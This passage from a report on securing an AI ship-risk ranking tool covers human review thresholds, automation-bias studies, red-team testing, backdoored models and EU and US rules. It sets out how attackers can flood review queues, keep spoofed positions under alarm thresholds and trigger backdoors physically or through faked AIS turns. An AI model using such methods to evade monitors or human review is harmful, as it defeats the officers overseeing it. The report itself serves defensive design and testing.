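where t is the chance that the track is false and q is the share of ships with false tracks that deserve inspection. Suppose q is one half. For a ship that the model scores at 0.05%, p′ passes the lower limit of 0.2% once t exceeds 0.3%. A sign of tampering can therefore be quite weak and still justify a review. The same reasoning applies if t is the chance that the model has a backdoor affecting this kind of track.

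### How often a tampering alarm is right

Suppose that 10 of the day's 10,000 tracks are false, and that a detector based on sensor disagreement catches 99% of them while raising a false alarm on 1% of genuine tracks. Its alarms break down as follows:

True alarms: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

False alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

Share of alarms that are right: 9.9 / 109.8 ≈ 9%

When genuine tracks outnumber false ones by almost a thousand to one, a detector that catches 99% of false tracks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones will be wrong in about ten of every eleven alerts. A vendor who quotes only the 99% leaves out the false-alarm rate, which largely determines the officers' workload.

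An alarm is still well worth reviewing, because it raises t from 0.1% to 9% and p′ for the harmless-looking ship to about 4.5%, more than 20 times the lower limit. It does not justify treating the crew as guilty. Officers need to know that t is only 9% after an alarm, or they will conclude after a week of false alarms that the detector is broken.

A second check with the same error rates would leave 9.8 true alarms and one false alarm, so when both checks raised an alarm, they would be right 91% of the time. This holds only if the two checks raise false alarms for unrelated reasons. The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common tampering is that day. If a transmitter has shifted the reported positions of 700 of a district's 1,000 ships, the same detector produces 693 true alarms and three false ones.

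### Triggers that do not depend on the score

The coast guard can now list the reasons for sending a track to an officer. The loads below are invented and assume no overlap.

| Reason for review | Tracks per day | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Score between the two limits | 200 | Ordinary cases that the model finds hard |
| Sensors disagree | 110 | A false position that makes a ship look harmless |
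| Lineage is missing | 30 | A reading from an unidentified source, or a pattern the model learned from records of unknown origin |
| The stakes are high | 40 | An error too costly to leave to the model |
| Random choice | 20 | Errors that nobody thought to look for |

By the same arithmetic, if missing a particular tanker near a passenger port would cost 5,000 instead of 500, the tool should clear it only when its estimated risk is below 0.02%. Nobody could verify that the model distinguishes 0.02% from 0.2%, so it is simpler to review every such ship.

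The random reviews are useful mainly because they show what the tool clears by mistake. They will rarely catch a given smuggler, who has about a 0.2% chance of selection on each visit.

### When reviews exceed the staff

These 400 reviews take 20 hours a day at three minutes each. One desk staffed around the clock can handle 480, which leaves room for 80 more. If an attacker made another 2,000 tracks look doubtful, perhaps with a single transmitter that shifts ships' positions across several districts, reviewing them would take 100 hours, or a day's work for 13 people. With only 80 spare reviews a day, the desk would need 25 days to clear the backlog, and most of the ships would be gone within hours.

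A patient attacker needs far fewer. Anything over 80 extra tracks a day makes the queue grow for as long as the attack continues.

The coast guard has to decide in advance what the tool does with a track that nobody reviews in time. If the tool clears the track, an attacker can get a smuggler through by flooding the queue. If it raises an alert, the attacker can flood the queue to tie up the patrol boats instead.

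One remedy is to cap the number of reviews and keep the most valuable ones. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes an existing method that minimises cost while holding the review rate below a set value. This is like raising the assumed cost of a review until the number of reviews fits under the cap. At a cost of 4 instead of 1, a perfect reviewer would see only ships with an estimated smuggling probability between 0.8% and 60%. But the cap also helps the attacker, because a smuggler's ship rated at 0.5%, which an officer would normally have reviewed, is now cleared automatically. The coast guard should therefore reserve the 90 daily places for ships with missing data lineage, high-stakes ships and ships chosen at random, whatever else is in the queue.

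The system should also stop treating tracks with a common cause as separate cases. When hundreds of sensor disagreements occur in one district, it should switch to the fallback mode instead of requesting hundreds of reviews.

### The Waymo backlog of December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, experienced this kind of overload without an attacker. On 20 December 2025, a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

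In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that some traffic signals had failed by noon but caused its cars no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for human review rose far above their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars remained stopped at dark intersections, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

The filing reports 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times and that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

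The review rule had worked during smaller outages. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. By then its fleet had grown to more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo told city supervisors that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for the whole fleet, as CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports. That is roughly one person for 36 cars, which is enough when cars need help at different times but not when one event affects hundreds of them.

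It is not fully settled how much of the delay came from the number of requests. CBS News says that cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, and experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected the same, whereas Waymo blames the surge in requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would, especially when one stopped car blocks another.

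Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Both changes address the shared cause instead of each car's request, and they make sense for a power cut. A coast guard should copy the alert but be careful about reducing requests. If its tool requested fewer reviews when many tracks were doubtful, an attacker would have a reason to create doubtful tracks.

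### What experiments show about automation bias

The cost formula depends on how often reviewers miss things, and they miss more when the software has already given them a wrong answer. The best-known measurement is in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). According to the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

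| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was simulated, and it was wrong far more often than a clinic would accept, so the percentages do not describe ordinary practice. Because the readers had an AI suggestion for every image, the experiment also cannot show how they would have done without one.

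Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made that comparison with a commercial product. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On those, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and eye tracking showed that they fixated on the images slightly less often. When the AI marked a healthy image as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39%, compared with 21% without AI.

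If the pattern carries over to ships, wrongly labeling a ship "ordinary" is more dangerous than raising a false alert, because it removes the officers' reason to look. Suppose the officers' miss rate rose from 29% to 61%, as the readers' did, while they still wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ships. The range worth reviewing would shrink from 0.42–5.5% to 0.77–2.7%. The study had only ten readers and a test set full of AI errors, so these figures show the likely direction of the effect but are too uncertain to use for planning.

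The effect of false alarms seems to vary with the reader's experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without AI. Very experienced readers' results did not change.

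Training only partly protects reviewers from faulty AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses for six cases, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of them. The doctors could choose whether to consult the advice. The group given errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group.

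#### Handing a case to a person does not restore independent judgement

Setting a review threshold means assuming that an officer who receives a doubtful case will judge it as if there were no tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians deciding how to treat patients with acute breathing failure. Each clinician handled three cases alone and six with AI predictions about three possible causes. For half the clinicians, the software withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. The table covers only the predictions at risk of being wrong.

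| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong prediction prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra misses. Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that nothing was wrong, even though all had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean that. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

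For the coast guard, "AIS and radar positions differ by 12 kilometres" is a better label for a review than "model unsure" because it shows the officer what to check and is harder to mistake for reassurance. The coast guard should also measure how often officers miss problems in cases the tool has sent them, since they may miss more than they do when working alone.

#### Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing

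In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one seemed to. The numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the support at random, but the result is troubling for sensor attacks, where the tool can always display a false track that supports its false conclusion.

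A study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, comes closest to an attack because the researchers secretly altered the AI's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms and that 30% of the AI's ratings were off by one category. When the radiologists saw the advice first, they followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases. This fell to 17.8% when they also saw heatmaps of which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The heatmap session always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

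The study recommends that radiologists read each image before seeing the AI's rating, yet those who did so still wrongly changed their minds after seeing it in 33.9% of cases. Recording a first reading does, however, let a colleague or supervisor see when an officer changed a correct verdict after looking at the tool.

A warning tied to the specific case may work better than general caution. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half also saw the chatbot's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. A coastal-watch version would need separate data as well as separate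 models, because three models given the same spoofed position could all show green.

#### Distrust is also possible

*AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. The participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In a summary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), the researchers report that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information removed this difference. They found no automation bias, and they caution that this is a single study.

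The results need not conflict with the medical ones, because a soldier approving a strike has an obvious reason to hesitate and a radiologist looking at an unmarked image does not. Most of the coast guard's reviews resemble the radiologist's task, but deciding whether to board a ship by force may be closer to the soldier's. Unwarranted distrust also leads to missed ships, so the coast guard needs to measure how often officers reject correct alerts as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

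### What reviewers need

Officers first need the raw readings. The score and the fused position both hide disagreement between sources, so the screen should show each source's position separately, with its time and usual error.

They also need the outside evidence described earlier, such as a call to the port. If no independent source exists for a ship, the officer should be able to record "cannot verify" instead of having to choose between "clear" and "alert".

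A longer review is worthwhile only for some ships. Suppose a six-minute review counts as a loss of 2 units instead of 1 and cuts officers' misses from 10% to 5%. The extra minutes prevent an average loss of 25p units, which exceeds the 1 unit they add when p is above 4%. A flat quota of three minutes per track would be too short for those ships, and a backlog would shorten reviews further by pushing officers to hurry through every track.

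Officers need the authority to reject the tool's recommendations. Rejecting one should not require a form and a supervisor's signature if accepting it takes one click. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises doctors to write a one-line note whenever they disagree with the AI and to practise disagreeing with it openly in meetings. After a year, the coast guard could use such notes to see where its tool tends to fail and which officers never overrule it. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) warns that responsibility becomes unclear when a model and a person share a decision. The log should therefore also record who set the review threshold, because an officer cannot answer for a ship that was never referred to them.

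## Testing whether the defences work together

To find out how often an attack gets past all the defences described so far, a coast guard's testers have to attack the complete tool while officers on duty are using it, and count the wrong patrol decisions. Testing each part separately is not enough, because the parts share data and an attacker can study them together.

### Testing the tool and its officers together

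Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, advise commanders to treat the operator and the machine as a single system, and want developers to test such systems under different operating conditions. A model trained to recognise flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, for example, may do badly in Germany, where the landscape looks different. The coast guard should likewise test its tool in storms as well as calm weather, and in quiet districts as well as crowded ones. Probasco and colleagues also want each tool limited to a defined set of tasks, since operators will otherwise use it for untested ones.

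The test should begin where false data would enter. A spoofed satellite signal enters through the ship's receiver, but transmitting one at sea could endanger passing ships. Testers can instead send the false signal to a spare receiver in a shielded room, record the resulting AIS messages, and add them to the tool's live feed. They need a private list of these messages so that a supervisor can stop any patrol sent after a ship that isn't there and the developers can keep the false tracks out of future training data.

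Officers should know that tests take place but not when, and should work through their normal queue at their normal speed. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A test that gives officers unlimited time would not detect that problem.

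The error-propagation graph described earlier can help testers choose attacks, because each arrow has a condition they can try to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues looked at how modules interact and identified 12 attack paths that earlier research had overlooked, several of which they demonstrated. Testers who attack one module at a time would probably miss such paths.

### How dependence changes the failure rate

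Suppose that separate tests give these results for a false position. It passes sensor fusion 10% of the time, a monitor that looks for sudden changes in rank 20% of the time, and an officer's review 30% of the time. If the three are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%

Independence is an assumption, and often a wrong one. The general formula is

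P(all fail) = P(F) × P(M | F) × P(R | F, M)

F, M and R mean that the attack passes fusion, the monitor and the reviewer, and the upright bar means "given that". The last term is therefore the officer's miss rate on attacks that have already passed the other two defences. If the officer sees only the fused picture, an attack that has fooled fusion will usually fool the officer too. With a miss rate of 90% on those attacks, the result is

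0.10 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.018, or 1.8%

This is three times the first estimate. Testing the officer separately would not reveal the increase, because an officer who misses 90% of the attacks that pass fusion and 23% of the others still misses about 30% overall. In the worst case, every attack that passes fusion also passes the other two defences, and the combined failure rate is 10%.

Measuring the last term takes many trials. If testers launch 1,000 attacks, about 100 pass fusion and 20 of those pass the monitor. An officer who misses 18 of the 20 has a measured miss rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The testers can narrow the range by collecting more attacks known to pass the first two stages and mixing them into the officers' ordinary reviews.

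The same arithmetic can help decide where to spend money. If displaying each sensor's position separately cut the officer's miss rate on these attacks from 90% to 40%, the overall rate would fall to 0.8%. Keeping the old display and halving the number of attacks that pass fusion would reduce it only to 0.9%. Changing the display would also probably cost less than buying a new radar.

### Attackers who know the defences

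An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, like those that got past the data filters in Koh and colleagues' experiments. Walter and colleagues' maritime fusion system has not been tested against adaptive attacks.

For the coastal-watch tool, the testers should receive the design documents, alarm thresholds and staffing rota, and should be free to try again after each failure. They would soon notice that the fallback mode starts when AIS and radar disagree by more than a kilometre for at least ten ships in an hour. An attacker could avoid triggering it by shifting the reported positions of only nine ships in an hour, or of fifty ships by 900 metres each. A real smuggler could also learn the thresholds, because staff change jobs and suppliers keep copies. A defence that works only while its settings are secret would need replacing after the first leak.

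The test report should give the success rate of the best attack as well as the average, since an attacker will use whichever attack works best. It should also state how many attempts the testers needed and what they knew about the system, because an attack that succeeded on the third try is more worrying than one that took a specialist team six months.

Suppose the testers try 300 attacks and none succeeds. As with the 300 trigger tests on the retrained model, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, but only for attacks like those they tried. If all 300 moved a ship to a false anchorage, the result doesn't show how well the defences handle slow drift or a backdoor. If the testers instead divide the trials equally among six kinds of attack, they have 50 of each, and if none of the 50 succeeds, the limit for that kind is 5.8%.

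The trials also have to be independent. Replaying one recorded track 300 times with slightly different noise is closer to one trial than to 300. Confirming even the optimistic estimate of 0.6% would take about 500 independent trials without a success.

The average success rate can also be low when some attacks always work. Suppose a false track has 1,000 possible variants, five of which succeed every time. If the testers pick a variant at random for each of their 300 trials, they have a 22% chance of never picking any of the five. They would then report a success rate below 1%, which is true of the average variant, but a smuggler who found one of the five would get through on every voyage.

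### When a physical trigger activates a poisoned model

The trigger for a backdoor can be a physical object or signal. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this with a camera-based detector of US traffic signs in *BadNets* (2017). Their training data included mislabelled images of stop signs with a small sticker on them. The detector then classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, while still recognising ordinary signs about as well as a clean model. It also misread a real stop sign near their office after they put a yellow sticky note on it.

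Physical triggers behave differently from digital ones, which are edited into images. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger and colleagues (2021) used seven everyday objects as triggers for face-recognition models. The attacks' success depended heavily on where the object was on the face. Four leading defences against digital triggers were ineffective against the physical ones, so developers need to test with real objects as well as edited images. The lidar experiments described earlier used unpoisoned models, so they tested only the sensor half of a combined attack.

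The smuggling ring could activate its backdoor in the coastal-watch tool by having the crew steer the trigger turns, or by having them hold a straight course and edit the ship's AIS messages to show those turns.

| Defence | Crew steers the turns | Crew fakes the turns in AIS messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | No detection if the supplier signed the poisoned tracks | Same |
| Checks on training data | Detection only if the planted tracks stand out | Same |
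| Trigger search | Detection only if testers try similar turns | Same |
| Satellite authentication | No detection, because the positions are true | No detection, because the crew edits the message afterwards |
| Comparison of sensors | No detection, because all the sources agree | Detection if the turns are wider than the permitted mismatch |
| Review based on the model's score | No detection, because the score is confidently low | Same |
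| Random review | Occasional detection | Occasional detection, more likely if the officer sees the radar track |

Sensor comparison is the only defence in the table whose result clearly changes, and a careful crew can evade it. If the alarm is set at one kilometre, faked turns 300 metres wide will not trigger it.

Whether fusion can expose a backdoor also depends on which model contains it. If it is in the camera's detection model, a panel on deck might trigger it, making a speedboat register as a ferry. Radar would still show an echo far too small for a ferry, so fusion can expose the error even if nobody knows the trigger. The ranking model works on the fused track, so if the backdoor is there, no later sensor comparison can correct the score.

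A faked trigger can also mislead an investigator who uses the simple diagnosis suggested earlier and reruns the model on verified radar positions. Those positions do not contain the turns, so the backdoor stays inactive and the ranking is correct. The investigator would conclude that the AIS data was the whole problem and leave the poisoned model in service. To avoid this, the investigator should also copy the unusual movement from the false track onto other suspicious tracks and check whether their scores fall.

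### What an assessor should ask for

A vendor may claim to have all these defences. An assessor should ask for results from each one, because a document describing a defence shows only that someone designed it.

| Defence | Evidence to ask for | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | A timed drill in which staff take a training file chosen by the assessor and list every model that used it | A supplier's certificate |
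| Checks on training data | The share of deliberately planted false tracks that filters and officers caught, for each kind of poison | A report that the filters found nothing |
| Model inspection and repair | Who controlled the training, which triggers the testers tried, and attack success before and after any repair | A high accuracy score |
| Sensor fusion | Records of what failed when staff disconnected each shared component, and the number of false alarms a day | The number of sensors |
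| Fallback procedure | The log of the last live exercise, including how many ships went unranked and how long recovery took | A written plan |
| Human review | Officers' miss rates on planted tracks, with and without the tool's advice, on quiet and busy shifts | Training certificates |
| Whole system | Every adaptive attack tried, including failures, and how many changed a patrol decision | Separate pass rates multiplied together |

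A compliance checklist can cover whether a test was done but not whether its results were good enough. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide from a German research institute, includes yes-or-no items such as whether an organisation has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. That is a sensible first question, but the coast guard could answer "yes" on the basis of the earlier invented test, in which 36 of 100 false positions changed the patrol decision. The assessor must also read the results and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

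The assessor should choose some of the test cases. A vendor who selects all of them can leave out the ones the tool fails, without falsifying anything.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these practices for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but those requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Articles 10, 14 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the areas listed in Annex III, which include law enforcement and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

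Systems that enter service before those dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If the coastal-watch tool counts as high-risk and entered service in 2026, the coast guard could therefore wait until 2030 to comply, unless it significantly redesigned the tool.

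The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to have suitable practices for the origin of data and for steps such as labelling and cleaning. Data sets must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The article does not mention poisoning, and a developer could arguably comply without being able to trace any record to the models trained on it.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve robustness. Systems that keep learning in service must also limit feedback loops, which is relevant to a tool that retrains on its own logs.

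Article 15 does not name sensor spoofing. A false AIS position does not clearly count as an input that makes the model err, because the model may correctly rank the voyage as reported. The general duty to resist outside interference probably covers spoofing, but a regulator or court may have to settle this. The article also sets no minimum success rate and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those used in machine-learning research. They note that unintended changes in a model's output can have hostile or innocent causes. Article 15 deals with faults and attacks in separate paragraphs, although an operator often cannot tell at first which has occurred.

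The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable human overseers to notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes how responsibility for this bias is divided unevenly between the companies that provide AI and the organisations that use it. Awareness is also a weak requirement, because trained doctors in the experiments described earlier still followed wrong advice. Measured miss rates would be better evidence that oversight works.

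The Act exempts military systems. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes this exemption as covering systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but the legal text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems that are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for those purposes. A navy that used the coastal-watch tool only for defence would be exempt, while a coast guard that also used it against ordinary smuggling probably would not be.

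The NIST taxonomy of attacks and the joint guidance of May 2025 are both voluntary. The taxonomy gives testers a common vocabulary and a list of attacks to consider, but vendors cannot comply with it as they would with a law.

### Whether the US directive should cover decision support

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version dates from 2023 and covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 version already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. The directive leaves out software that only recommends targets, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this omission rests on a mistaken belief that a person's formal approval preserves human judgement. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*,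 the directive also contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it in late July, and none appears to have been published since, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the update to cover decision-support systems directly. They make four proposals:

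- The directive should require a named person to be accountable for each engagement and operators to review every AI-generated target at each stage, with logs and mandatory legal reviews.
- The Pentagon should fund more testing, including realistic simulated "military ranges", and automated ways to find and fix tampering.
- It should buy only systems that meet standards for resisting manipulation and for leaving a readable record of their reasoning.
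- It should train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise the ways these systems fail.

The testing proposal addresses combined failures most directly. Reviewing each target at every stage would help less than it seems if all the reviewers see the same fused picture. Three officers who each miss 90% of the attacks that reach them would together miss 73%, even if their errors were independent.

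*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover software that directs a group of drones on its own, but it would not clearly cover a tool that ranks targets for a person to approve, so much of the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe would remain. Just Security favours tighter definitions over a complete rewrite.

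Kunertova argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, although attacks may have greater consequences. That is a reason to rely largely on existing practice. In one of her future scenarios, disciplined cyber hygiene and resilient power supplies keep the problems manageable. But she also describes more dangerous scenarios and recommends changes to NATO's training and backup systems.

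Her argument is right about much of the problem. Access controls, signed files, logs and rehearsed backups are ordinary security practice, and they would stop an intruder who tried to alter stored tracks. But they would not stop a supplier that signs false tracks with its own key, or a crew that broadcasts a false position, because neither has to break into anything. The tests of data, sensors and officers described above are needed against those attacks, whether the Pentagon requires them in a new directive or under its existing rules.

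The existing rules also work only if people follow them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, which surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether their system would be monitored continuously after deployment, and officials on four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, and 10 are too few to represent the rest. The principles come from a 2021 memo rather than a binding instruction, and the office that helps teach them had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.
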